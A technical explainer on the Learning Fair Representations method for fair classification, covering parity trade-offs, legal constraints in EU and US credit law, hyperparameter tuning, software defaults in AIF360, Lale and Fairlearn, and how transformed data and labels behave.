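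Equal rates can also hide bad treatment of qualified people. Zemel and colleagues mention an employer who equalizes interview rates by deliberately interviewing unqualified members of the protected group, expecting them to fail. Hiring remains as discriminatory as before. *Machine learning fairness notions* describes parity as particularly easy to game in this way.

LFR makes deliberate gaming harder because the vendor doesn't see the protected attribute, but the same result is still possible. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) point out in *Fair Representation* that even a representation that hides the protected attribute perfectly can lead to maximally unequal true positive rates. Suppose half the men and half the women would repay, and the representation is a single yes-or-no value. For men, the value is "yes" only if they would repay. For women, it is "yes" only if they would default.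 Half of each group has a "yes", so the value doesn't help predict someone's sex, and Lz is zero. A bank that lends to everyone with a "yes" approves every man who would repay and no woman who would. If two thirds of the applicants are men, the rule is right for two thirds of applicants, and a bank that looked only at accuracy and the parity gap might keep it.

That is an extreme case. Shen and colleagues prove that such disparities stay small when the representation also predicts the label well. But when base rates differ, no representation can both hide the attribute perfectly and predict the label perfectly.

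The cause of a difference between groups doesn't settle whether their acceptance rates should be equal. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a painful congenital disorder that is more common in one group because discrimination has forced its members to live near polluting factories. A treatment during pregnancy cures the disorder but leaves the child with monthly migraines, and a perfectly accurate test shows who needs it. Although injustice caused the difference, equal treatment rates would be wrong, because they would leave some sick children untreated or give some healthy children migraines, with no benefit to anyone.

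Their other case supports the opposite conclusion. After a flood, an algorithm sends rescue drones where they are likely to save the most people, in the crowded city rather than the suburbs. One group lives mostly in the city, so its members are ten times more likely to survive. The data are accurate and no injustice led people to live where they do, but the suburban group still has a strong claim to an equal chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues admit this case is less clear-cut and favour a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved.

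The two cases suggest asking both why the groups differ and how the decision affects people. For loans, the second question weakens the argument from life's bias. If single parents really find it harder to repay, approving more of them on the same terms will leave some with debts they can't manage. Smaller instalments might help them more than an equal approval rate would. The argument from measurement bias doesn't have this problem, because the women whom the records misrepresent can repay.

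### How much accuracy parity costs

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that when base rates differ between groups, any classifier that satisfies parity exactly must make at least a certain number of errors. The result applies to every method, including LFR.

Let p₀ and p₁ be the two groups' base rates, and let q be the share of each group that the classifier approves. If 31% of a group have a favourable label and the classifier approves 20%, it must be wrong about at least 11% of the group, even if every approval is correct. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its approval rate:

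Err₀ ≥ |p₀ − q| and Err₁ ≥ |p₁ − q|

Parity means that q is the same for both groups. Going from p₀ to q and then from q to p₁ can't be shorter than going directly from p₀ to p₁, so

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

On Adult, Zhao and Gordon give base rates of 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, a difference of 0.197. If acceptance rates are equal, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 19.7%, so at least one must be 9.8% or more. The theorem doesn't determine how the errors are divided between the groups. If the classifier predicts a high income for 11.3% of each group, it could in principle be right about every woman, but it would be wrong about at least 19.7% of the men.

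If the parity gap isn't zero, one subtracts it from the bound:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − parity gap

For LFR's own scores the gap is at most ½ Lz, so the errors sum to at least the base-rate difference minus ½ Lz. (Error here means the average distance between a person's score and their label.)

The bound is usually less restrictive than it sounds. Zhao and Gordon trained neural networks on Adult with an adversary trained to predict sex from each network's last hidden layer, and they varied the weight on defeating the adversary. The table compares their results with the bound. Its last row, derived from the base rates, describes a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone.

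| | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Parity gap | Lowest sum the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| Weight 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| Weight 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| Weight 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |
| Low income for everyone | 0.246 | 0.423 | 0 | 0.197 |

Even the network without an adversary made more errors than exact parity requires. The theorem rules out a perfect classifier with equal rates, but ordinary classifiers already make enough errors that the theorem may not force them to lose any accuracy. At a weight of 5, the gap fell from 0.189 to 0.032 while the overall error rose by 0.9 percentage points. Increasing the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error but hardly changed the gap.

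### Errors against which labels?

Zhao and Gordon count a prediction as an error whenever it disagrees with the recorded label. This matters because the dispute over equal acceptance rates is partly about whether those labels are right.

Suppose 50 of the bank's 100 men and 50 of its 100 women were reliable borrowers. Lenient treatment led the bank to record 10 unreliable men as having repaid, and harsh treatment led it to record 10 reliable women as having defaulted. The recorded base rates are therefore 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women. A model that approves exactly the 50 reliable people in each group has a parity gap of zero. It disagrees with the records on 10% of the men and 10% of the women, and in every case the record is wrong. Measured against the records, its error rates sum to 0.20, the smallest total that the theorem allows.

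If the difference between groups comes from bias in life, equal acceptance rates cause real prediction errors. The Adult dataset records what people earned, so predicting a high income for a woman who had a low one is a mistake, even if her pay was unjust. A supporter of parity may reply that her low pay shouldn't count against her. That supporter is arguing about how to use the prediction, and concedes that parity makes it less accurate.

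Even when the labels are biased, equalizing acceptance rates doesn't identify the people whose records are wrong. LFR's Ly term rewards agreement with those same labels, so LFR has no way to identify the 10 reliable women recorded as defaulters. It could raise the women's approval rate to 50% by approving 10 other women instead.

A gap in a model's performance isn't proof of biased labels either. Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that small groups are harder to learn from a limited sample, so a model may serve them worse even if every label is correct. The supporting theorem is weaker than this claim. It shows only that a ratio of the two groups' costs can't always stay below ¼, and that ratio can be 1 even when the costs are equal. Still, the difficulty of learning from small groups is relevant to a dataset like German credit, which includes 310 women, and collecting more data may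 help more there than enforcing parity.

### Equality by making people worse off

Model A, one of the invented models from the first section, approves 56 of 100 men and 44 of 100 women. The bank could close this parity gap by approving 12 more women or by refusing 12 more men, and LFR's Lz term doesn't favour either option.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. According to Larry Temkin, Derek Parfit named it in a 1991 lecture, though opponents of equality had long made the same point. If equality is good in itself, then refusing the 12 men is an improvement in at least one respect, even though no woman is better off, and many people find that absurd.

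A conference abstract published by ECPR, an association of political scientists, lists three replies to the levelling-down objection. One is that levelling down can be better in one respect and still much worse overall, so egalitarians can accept the conclusion without embarrassment. Another is that equality is valuable only under certain conditions, for example when someone benefits from it. The third is that living under an unequal distribution can itself be bad for a person, so levelling down may benefit someone after all. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill argues that the scope of egalitarian principles depends on the different ways in which unequal distributions can be bad. Refusing more men might do some good if unequal approval rates are bad because they mark women as second-class customers, but not if they are bad because women lack credit.

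The conditional reply is the most useful for someone applying LFR, because it suggests simply comparing each group's approval rate before and after. If both groups end at 44%, the bank has levelled down. If both end at 56%, it has levelled up, but at least 4 of the 12 additional women approved would default, because Model A already approves 32 of the 40 women who would repay.

The risk of levelling down depends partly on the dataset. If Az is too large, LFR could drift towards refusing everyone on Adult, where most labels are unfavourable, and towards approving everyone on German credit, where most are favourable. The levelling-down objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed, as with university admissions, because every place one applicant loses goes to another.

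### What the law allows

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age aren't special categories, so their use depends on general data protection and equality law.

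Because of the ban on sharing, a bank that develops its own scoring system probably couldn't rely on Article 10(5) to send customers' ethnicity to an outside party that builds the LFR representation. It is also doubtful that the article covers LFR with separate feature weights for each group, which needs the applicant's group for every decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a broader permission in a new Article 4a, so it is worth checking the text currently in force before relying on it.

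In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring of home loans. It also generally bars them from considering either in any aspect of a credit transaction. Separate feature weights for men and women are hard to reconcile with that rule. With a single set of weights, the decision doesn't use the applicant's sex, but LFR still needs that information for training, and many lenders wouldn't have it. The law is also less settled on whether using sex in training counts as considering it.

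Age is a partial exception, because Regulation B allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. That condition would not protect customers aged 25 or under, whom researchers often treat as the protected group in the German credit dataset. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing liability under Regulation B for neutral policies that have unequal effects, which would weaken a lender's legal reason to reduce a parity gap.

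### When LFR's aim fits

Parity is a reasonable aim for LFR when these conditions hold:

- The user can explain why the recorded difference between the groups shouldn't affect the decision, and has evidence for any factual part of that explanation. For measurement bias, the evidence might be that lenders recorded the same late payment differently for men and women.
- A favourable decision helps the additional people who receive it, or at least does them little harm.
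- The lower approval rate will rise, or the number of places is fixed.
- The user may lawfully train on the protected attribute, and either may use it in decisions or can manage with one set of feature weights.

A model that selects people for job interviews, with past managers' ratings as its label, could meet all four conditions. The ratings may reflect the managers' prejudices, an unsuccessful interview does a candidate little harm, and the number of interviews is usually fixed. The employer would still have to check who gets hired. A loan model trained on accurate repayment records is a doubtful case because unaffordable debt can harm borrowers. A test that decides who needs medical treatment is a poor fit if its labels are reliable, because patients need a correct diagnosis more than equal treatment rates.

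## Setting the weights and fitting the model

LFR has four numbers to set before fitting: the weights Ax, Ay and Az, and the number of prototypes K. Only the ratios between the weights affect which solution is best, because multiplying all three by the same positive number scales the whole loss without moving its minimum. One can therefore fix one weight and vary the other two.

### What each setting does

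The four borrowers from the earlier example show how quickly Az can take over. Ana, Bea, Carl and Dan have savings of 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5. Ana and Bea belong to the protected group, and Bea and Dan repaid. Suppose Ay is 1, Ax is 0, the two prototypes always sit at equal distances on either side of 1, and training can choose any scores. The best scores are then 0 for the lower prototype and 1 for the upper one. Write m for Dan's weight on the upper prototype, which is also Ana's weight on the lower one. Bea and Carl always have weights of 0.5, so the loss is

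L = 2 log 2 − 2 log m + Az(2m − 1)

For any Az between 1 and 2, this is lowest when m = 1/Az.

| Az | Best prototypes | Lz | Gap in mean scores | Ly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | as far apart as possible | 1 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| 1.25 | 0.31 and 1.69 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 and 1.35 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2.20 |
| 1.75 | 0.86 and 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 2.51 |
| 2 or more | both at 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 |

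When Az is 1 or less, the fairness term doesn't change the solution. When Az is 2 or more, the resulting classifier is constant. Any compromise between these outcomes requires a value between 1 and 2.

Larger datasets don't necessarily have such a narrow window, but the results can still change abruptly. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) compared LFR with an adversarial method on Adult and a diabetes dataset while varying the trade-off between accuracy and discrimination. At certain points, a small change in the trade-off produced a different form of model, so the results jumped. Between those points, changing it often made little difference.

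Ax keeps the prototypes close to the data. When Ax is 0 (the first row of the table), nothing stops the prototypes from drifting apart without limit, and the reconstructions become meaningless. When Ax is very large, the prototypes settle at 0.23 and 1.77, where everyone's reconstruction equals their real savings. But the two groups have different savings, so Lz stays at 0.65. A high Ax therefore preserves proxies for the protected attribute along with the other information in the data.

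Raising Ay favours prototypes that separate people who repaid from people who didn't. In this example it has the same effect as lowering Az. If Ay is 0, training doesn't use the labels. The prototype scores appear only in the term that Ay weights, so they keep their random starting values and LFR's own predictions are noise, although the membership weights may still be useful.

Fairlearn drops the label term if the user supplies no labels, and the fitted model then can't make predictions. It also drops the fairness term if the user doesn't supply the protected attribute, so the representation isn't trained for parity.

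The number of prototypes, K, limits how much detail the representation can hold. Each person's membership weights sum to one, so K prototypes describe a person with K − 1 independent numbers. With one prototype, everyone has the same representation, and with two, each person is described by a single number between 0 and 1. When Zemel and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes, larger values gave better accuracy and worse fairness.

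Changing K can also change the strength of the fairness term. In code that divides Lz by the number of prototypes, as Ren and MacKay's does, the largest possible Lz is 2/K instead of 2. Increasing K from 5 to 30 without changing Az then makes the fairness term up to six times weaker.

### The 2013 search and its results

Zemel and colleagues fixed Ax at 0.01 and chose Ay from 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10. They chose Az from the same five values and 0, which makes 30 combinations. They compared the fitted models on validation data and measured the chosen model on a separate test set.

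Learning Fair Representations selects models by two separate rules, the lowest discrimination (the paper's name for the parity gap) and the largest value of accuracy minus discrimination.

Zemel and colleagues compared LFR with three other methods. The baseline was ordinary logistic regression, with no fairness measure. The other two were regularized logistic regression, which is Kamishima and colleagues' penalty method, and fair naive Bayes, from earlier work by Kamiran and Calders. Fair naive Bayes ranks the people in the protected group who have unfavourable labels by how likely a favourable label seemed. It relabels those at the top until both groups have the same rate of favourable labels, then trains naive Bayes on the altered data. Zemel and colleagues tried five penalty strengths for regularized logistic regression and four variants of fair naive Bayes.

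Besides German credit and Adult, "Learning Fair Representations" uses a much larger dataset, Health, with 147,473 patients and 1,157 features. The task is to predict whether a patient will spend any days in hospital in a given year, and the protected attribute is being over 65.

LFR reached very low discrimination with fairly high accuracy on all three datasets and under both rules. It also had the highest consistency on all three. Fair naive Bayes did well on Adult but considerably worse on Health. Regularized logistic regression limited discrimination more dependably than fair naive Bayes but didn't match LFR overall. The paper presents these comparisons as bar charts without printing the values, so they are better evidence for how the methods rank than for how large the differences are.

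Zemel and colleagues were surprised that LFR did so well, since it penalises differences in the representation and not in the predictions. The earlier bound explains much of this result. They measure discrimination as the gap in mean scores, which can't exceed ½ Lz for LFR's own predictions, so a low Lz on the test data guarantees low measured discrimination.

The paper's accuracy measure also uses scores. Someone who repaid and has a score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 correct. Neither measure evaluates the yes-or-no decisions a bank would make by applying a cut-off to the scores.

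Both selection rules can favour useless models. A constant classifier has no discrimination, so no model can score better under the first rule. The second rule is better but can still rank a constant classifier above a trained network. For the networks that Zhao and Gordon trained on Adult, accuracy minus the parity gap is 0.654 without an adversary and 0.725 with an adversary weight of 1, while predicting a low income for everyone gives 0.754. Only the networks with weights of 5 and 50 score higher, at 0.802 and 0.771.

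The accuracy axis of the 2013 charts ends at 0.8, only slightly above the accuracy of a constant classifier on Adult. The charts don't show that LFR's output was constant, but balanced accuracy would have been a better test.

The search for LFR also had more chances to find a low gap, because it covered 30 combinations of weights, compared with five settings for regularized logistic regression and four variants of fair naive Bayes.

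Later researchers have searched quite different ranges. *FairOD* (2020), a paper on fair outlier detection, used LFR for comparison, with Az between 0.0001 and 0.9 and Ax equal to 1 − Az. Az was therefore at most nine times Ax, whereas in the 2013 search every nonzero Az was at least ten times Ax. Two papers can thus both report results for "LFR" without having tried any of the same ratios of Az to Ax.

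### Software defaults

The Python packages also use different starting points. Lale, a library for building machine-learning pipelines, wraps the LFR code in AIF360. AIF360 itself has two versions, one of which follows the conventions of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning.

| | K | Ax | Ay | Az | Az/Ay | Limit on fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360, main version | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 iterations or loss evaluations |
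| AIF360, scikit-learn version | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 200 iterations |
| Lale | 5 | 0.01 | 50 | 1 | 0.02 | not listed |
| Fairlearn | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 iterations |

AIF360's documentation lists the defaults as Ay = 1 and Az = 50, while Lale's lists them as Az = 1 and Ay = 50. This looks like a slip, as if someone had swapped the names but not the numbers. If the code matches the documentation, the default weight on fairness relative to prediction is 2,500 times lower in Lale than in AIF360. Setting both weights explicitly avoids this discrepancy.

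For automatic tuning, Lale also lists ranges of 1 to 20 prototypes and 0 to 100 for each weight. With one prototype (K = 1), every model is constant, so a tuner that rewards only a small parity gap could select K = 1. Lale does remove the protected attribute from the features by default, which is a sensible precaution.

Fairlearn has the most recent version of LFR. Its change list, *v0.13.0*, records the addition of LFR as PrototypeRepresentationLearner, and piwheels' *fairlearn* dates that release to 19 October 2025. The next release came out on 7 June 2026, and Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* lists a fix to how the class handles degenerate values of the protected attribute. The default of two prototypes keeps the fit simple, but it reduces each person to one number, which is probably too little for a vendor with a different task.

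Documentation gives users limited help. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the documentation of fairness methods in several toolkits. For LFR in AIF360, it found a description of the approach and the fairness definition, but no clear statement of which datasets the method suits or what kinds of protected groups it can handle. AIF360's parameter list describes Az as the weight of the fairness term but doesn't explain whether the other terms are sums over people or averages. AIF360's demonstration notebooks show that this difference can determine whether Az has any effect.

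### Two notebooks and a problem of scale

AIF360 has had two demonstration notebooks (documents that mix code, results and commentary) for LFR, an older and a newer one. Both use the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute and 34,189 training records.

The older notebook doesn't set any weights, so it very likely used the defaults, which were already 50 for Az and 1 for Ay in AIF360's early documentation. The loss started above 20,000 and ended near 15,083. Lz can't exceed 2, so with Az at 50, the fairness term can't have contributed more than 100 to the loss.

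A small term can still affect the fit if ignoring it would barely lower the other terms, but on Adult ignoring the fairness term lowers the label loss substantially. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes. A model that predicts those two rates instead of one overall rate lowers the label loss by about 0.026 per person, or nearly 900 over 34,189 people, and adds at most 100 to the fairness term. The optimiser therefore reaches a lower total loss by keeping the groups apart. Az would have to be above 2,000 before predicting separate rates for men and women stopped lowering the total loss.

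The results fit that account. In the recorded labels, women's rate of high incomes was 0.197 below men's. In LFR's predictions, it was 0.215 below with a cut-off of 0.5, and between 0.258 and 0.501 below at the four lower cut-offs tested. The notebook nonetheless states that the preprocessing "has reduced the disparity in favorable outcomes".

Comparing predictions with recorded labels can make LFR look worse than it is, because an ordinary classifier's predictions can also have a larger gap than the labels it was trained on. But these figures give no evidence that LFR reduced the gap.

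The notebook ends with an automatic check for success that tests only consistency. LFR passed, with consistency rising from 0.739 to 1.000 on the test data. The notebook appears to look for neighbours in the transformed data, which favours LFR. Those data are very compressed. The three main directions of variation accounted for 43% of the variation in the original training features and practically all of it after the transformation. A consistency of 1 is not very informative in that setting, and it can occur alongside a parity gap of over 20 points.

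The newer notebook standardises the features, uses 10 prototypes and sets Ax = 0.1, Ay = 1 and Az = 2. It prints each loss term so that users can follow the fit.

| Step | Lx | Ly | Lz | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.532 | 0.820 | 0.0103 | 1.094 |
| 1,000 | 2.481 | 0.540 | 0.0058 | 0.800 |
| 2,250 | 1.790 | 0.459 | 0.0203 | 0.678 |
| 4,250 | 1.692 | 0.450 | 0.0095 | 0.638 |

The total in the last row is 0.1 × 1.692 + 1 × 0.450 + 2 × 0.0095 = 0.638. An Ly of 0.450 can't be a sum over 34,189 people, so this code must use averages. Dividing the older notebook's final loss by the number of records gives 0.441, close to the newer notebook's Ly. This suggests that the older code summed the losses over all rows and that someone later changed it to average them, though there is no mention of a change in either notebook.

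When the loss uses averages, the small fairness weight is effective. Using the difference in base rates still lowers the loss by only 0.026, but giving men and women mean scores 0.197 apart requires an Lz of at least 0.39, which adds 0.79. Even if the code divides Lz by the 10 prototypes, the increase is 0.079, about three times the reduction. An Az of 2 is therefore much stronger in the newer notebook than an Az of 50 was in the older one.

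The four borrowers show the same effect. With summed losses, the useful range of Az was 1 to 2. With 100 copies of each borrower, it would be 100 to 200. With averaged losses, it is 0.25 to 0.5 regardless of the number of copies.

This also casts doubt on a literal reading of the 2013 formulas, which add up Lx and Ly over people. With 30,000 training records from Adult and the most favourable weights in the 2013 search (Ay = 0.1 and Az = 10), using the base rates would lower the weighted prediction term by about 78, while the weighted fairness term could never exceed 20. It is hard to see how LFR could have achieved such low discrimination if the losses were summed this way. Zemel and colleagues' experiments probably used averages, or some other scaling that the paper doesn't describe.

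In the newer notebook's table, Lz was about as low at the random start as at the end, because an untrained model treats everyone nearly alike. At step 1,000 it was lower still. A model that gives everyone a score equal to the overall rate of high incomes, about 24%, has an Ly of 0.55, and at step 1,000 LFR had only reached 0.540. Stopping there would have given a very low Lz but a nearly constant classifier. Most of what LFR learned about income came in the next 1,250 steps, while Lz more than tripled.

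These limits may well stop the fit too early. FairDiverse, which derives from the same original code as AIF360, estimates the slope of the loss by changing each parameter slightly in turn and recomputing the loss. With 10 prototypes and 18 features there are 190 parameters, so one slope estimate takes 191 evaluations. If AIF360 does the same, its limit of 5,000 evaluations allows about 26 slope estimates. The older notebook's run ended at step 5,000 with the loss still falling.

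### Defaults that produced unusable data

Badran, Côté and colleagues (2022), in *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?*, ran AIF360's LFR on German credit, Adult and COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, with sex as the protected attribute. LFR didn't work on these datasets with the default settings. Some of the transformed data had wrongly transformed features, and some contained only one label value, so a classifier couldn't learn anything from it.

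They adjusted LFR's settings by hand, following the recommendations of the 2013 paper, only until the output was usable. They then trained logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on ten random splits of each dataset.

Their fairness measure was the lower group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the higher group's, so 1 means parity. For accuracy they reported F1, which combines the share of favourable predictions that are correct with the share of favourable cases that the model identifies. On COMPAS, LFR raised the fairness ratio from 0.749 to 0.976 with the random forest and from 0.690 to 0.963 with logistic regression, while F1 fell by about 0.02 each time. That is a good trade-off if F1 reflects how useful the predictions are in practice.

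For the other two datasets, it helps to add a classifier that gives everyone the favourable prediction. Its F1 follows from the base rate.

| | Ratio without LFR | Ratio with LFR | F1 without LFR | F1 with LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, random forest | 0.821 | 0.856 | 0.798 | 0.812 |
| German, logistic regression | 0.860 | 0.862 | 0.806 | 0.814 |
| German, favourable for everyone | 1 | – | 0.824 | – |
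| Adult, random forest | 0.000 | 0.887 | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.000 | 0.891 | 0.484 | 0.404 |
| Adult, favourable for everyone | 1 | – | 0.39 | – |

On German credit, the constant classifier beats every model on both measures. On Adult, the ratio of zero without LFR means that one sex, presumably women, received no favourable predictions, so almost any change would have looked like an improvement. With LFR, both models had an F1 only slightly above the constant classifier's. Their average ratio is below 1, so they weren't constant in every run, but these figures don't show that they were much better than a constant classifier.

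Badran and colleagues found that LFR was the strongest of three pre-processing methods for fairness in most of their tests, but also the only one that significantly reduced F1. They recommend an automatic search over the settings that considers both fairness and accuracy. They had to recode the German credit labels from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1 because AIF360's LFR accepts only 0 and 1.

### A fitting procedure

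The failures above are mostly avoidable, at the cost of some extra runs. A reasonable order of work is as follows.

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, and code the labels as 0 and 1. Standardise each feature by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation, and apply the same two numbers to the validation and test sets. Otherwise a column with large units will dominate the distances. Then look at some membership weights. Squared distances add up over features, so with many columns nearly every weight can end up close to 0 or 1. Dividing all the features by the same constant softens them.

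2. Print Lx, Ly and Lz separately, at the start and as the fit proceeds. AIF360 prints nothing unless the user asks for it. To find out whether the code sums or averages, compute the loss on the data and again on two copies of the data. If Ly doubles, the code sums, and a useful Az will grow with the dataset. Compare the final Ly with that of a constant model, which is −b log b − (1 − b) log(1 − b) per person, where b is the overall share of favourable labels. If the loss is still falling when the run hits its limit, raise the limit.

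3. Search on the validation set. Hold Ay at 1 and vary Az in factors of ten, until the lowest value has no visible effect on the parity gap and the highest gives a constant classifier. Then take smaller steps between those two, and try a few values of Ax and K. Train the downstream classifier that will actually make the decisions on each representation. A safer rule than either of the 2013 ones is to set the largest acceptable parity gap in advance and choose the model with the best balanced accuracy among those that meet it.

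4. Repeat each promising setting with several random seeds. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* describes LFR as sensitive to its starting values and often prone to getting stuck, though enough attempts gave good results. For one combination of weights, the run with the lowest training loss is the natural one to keep. Record how much the gap and the accuracy vary between seeds, because a setting that works once in ten runs will be hard to maintain when the bank refits the model next year.

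5. Reject constant and nearly constant outputs before looking at fairness at all. Count the predictions in each class, check that balanced accuracy is clearly above 0.5, and check that the scores differ between people. Membership weights that are all close to 1/K also deserve suspicion. They make Lz almost zero but can leave small differences between people, which a vendor can magnify again by rescaling the columns.

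*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) tuned LFR and its competitors by five-fold cross-validation and kept an independent test set for the final measurement. Five-fold cross-validation divides the training data into five parts and uses each in turn for validation. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) tried 100 random combinations of settings for each of its methods and kept the combination that predicted the label best. It then retrained the model across the whole range of fairness weights. Retraining takes longer, but it shows the decision-maker the available compromises instead of only one.

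With any method, searching over settings makes the parity gap of the chosen setting look smaller than it is. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) used additional datasets for tuning because tuning on one validation set means measuring the gap on it many times. It also notes that a training step that is much too small can leave a representation random, which makes it very likely fair but useless for prediction.

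The effect of repeated measurement is large on the German credit dataset. With a validation set of 300 people, 93 of them women, and approval rates near 70%, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 6 percentage points. If all 30 combinations in the 2013 grid had a true gap of 10 points and their errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would probably be close to zero. The real effect is smaller because every model is judged on the same people, so the errors are partly shared. It is still a good reason to leave the test set untouched until the choice is final, and to report the gap measured there.

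## What the classifier receives, and why its type matters

After the data owner fits LFR, the vendor needs a table to train a classifier on. Software called LFR produces several different tables, and the classifier can behave quite differently depending on which one it gets.

### Membership weights, reconstructions and random draws

One option is to give the classifier the K membership weights. Zemel and colleagues trained a linear model on these weights to test whether the representation could serve a second task. Fairlearn's transform method also returns the weights.

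Another option is to hand over the reconstructions. AIF360's main version and FairDiverse both return a table with the original columns, filled with reconstructed values. The vendor's existing software will run on this table because the column names haven't changed, but a "husband" column that used to hold only 0 and 1 might now hold 0.37.

The data owner could also release only the index of one prototype, drawn at random with the membership weights as probabilities. The 2013 paper defines parity in terms of this output, requiring that a random member of the protected group be as likely to be assigned to each prototype as a random member of the other group. Fairlearn, AIF360 and FairDiverse don't document a method for this draw, but it takes one line of code once you have the weights.

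For Ana, who has savings of 0.5, with prototypes at 0 and 2, the outputs are:

| Output | What the vendor sees for Ana | Number of columns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership weights | 0.881 and 0.119 | K |
| Reconstruction | savings of 0.238 | same as the original data |
| Random draw | "prototype 1" (probability 0.881) or "prototype 2" (probability 0.119) | 1 |
| LFR's own score | 0.272 | 1 |

The last row needs no downstream classifier, and most of the 2013 evidence concerns it. In *ENH implement fair representation learner* (2024), the developer taharallouche proposed adding LFR to Fairlearn. The reviewer Hilde Weerts pointed out that the main 2013 experiments use LFR's own predictions, which made it look to her more like an end-to-end method than pre-processing. She also found it unclear how a particular classifier would use the membership weights as input.

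People sometimes use the name LFR even more loosely. fairlib's *Learning Fair Representations (LFR)* describes a neural network that turns each person into a vector of, say, eight numbers. Results from that code are weak evidence about the prototype method.

### How much a reconstruction can contain

A reconstruction has as many columns as the original data but usually much less in it. Because the membership weights sum to one, the last weight is one minus the others, and the formula for the reconstruction becomes

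x̂ = v_K + Σₖ Mₖ (vₖ − v_K), summing over k = 1 to K − 1

Each person's reconstruction is the prototype v_K plus a weighted sum of the same K − 1 fixed directions. With two prototypes, all the reconstructions lie on the straight line between them. With five, they vary along at most four independent directions, however many columns the table has.

LFR can compress data severely. In the transformed data from AIF360's older notebook, *demo lfr.ipynb*, three directions hold practically all the variation, with 63% in the first and 33% in the second. A vendor who receives this table has about three numbers per person, spread over 18 columns. Two of the columns are still called "sex" and "race", so the data owner should remove them before passing the table on.

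The membership weights have the same limit of K − 1 dimensions, but within those dimensions they blur nothing. With squared distances and one set of feature weights (all equal to 1 here, to keep the formula short),

log(Mₖ / M_K) = 2x·(vₖ − v_K) + a constant

so anyone who takes logarithms gets back K − 1 weighted sums of the original features. In the savings example there is only one feature, and the formula gives x = 1 + ¼ log(M₂/M₁). Ana's weights of 0.881 and 0.119 give 1 + ¼ × (−2) = 0.5, which is exactly what she has in savings. If there are more prototypes than features and they aren't arranged in some special way, the weights determine every feature. The vendor needs the prototypes to do the calculation directly, but a flexible classifier can learn a good approximation from the training data.

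The softmax adds no protection, so LFR hides the protected attribute only to the extent that those K − 1 sums exclude information about it.

### AIF360 also replaces the labels

AIF360's main version changes the label column as well as the features. The documentation lists a cut-off for the transform method, 0.5 by default, "used for binary label prediction", but doesn't explain what happens to the original labels. The older notebook makes this fairly clear, because the gap between men's and women's labels changes with the cut-off even though the people and the fitted model stay the same. Recorded incomes can't depend on a cut-off, so the labels in the transformed data must be LFR's own yes-or-no predictions.

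This follows from how the *AI Fairness 360* toolkit works. A transformation may modify the features, the labels or both, and the software handles predictions and true labels the same way (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018). The user normally transforms the training data and then trains a classifier on the result, so with LFR the classifier learns to predict what LFR would predict.

The four borrowers in the earlier example have LFR scores of 0.272 for Ana, 0.5 for Bea and Carl, and 0.728 for Dan. If only scores above 0.5 count as favourable, the new labels mark only Dan as having repaid, although Bea repaid too. A classifier that reproduces these labels is 100% accurate when measured against them, but it is right about only three of the four borrowers' actual outcomes.

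LFR's rule is also easy to copy. Unless the prototypes are arranged unusually, its cut-off corresponds to a single straight boundary through the reconstructed data that separates the two labels completely, and most classifiers can learn this boundary almost perfectly. LFR-DT, LFR-NB, LFR-MLP and LFR-kNN may therefore all perform very well and almost identically on replaced labels, but this shows only that all four can learn the same rule.

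Testing can go wrong in the same way. According to Bellamy and colleagues, AIF360's classification metrics accept either the original or the transformed dataset as the source of the true labels. For LFR, only the original dataset is correct.

Badran and colleagues found that some transformed datasets had only one label value, and label replacement probably explains this too. About 24% of people in Adult have high incomes, so if LFR's scores all stay fairly close to 0.24, none exceeds 0.5 and every new label is unfavourable. On German credit, scores close to 0.70 would make every label favourable.

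Bias in the recorded labels is a weak reason to give the vendor LFR's predictions instead, because LFR learned those predictions from the same labels. Relabelling methods such as fair naive Bayes equalise the two groups' label rates, but AIF360's LFR has no such step, so the gap between those rates can grow, as it did in the notebook.

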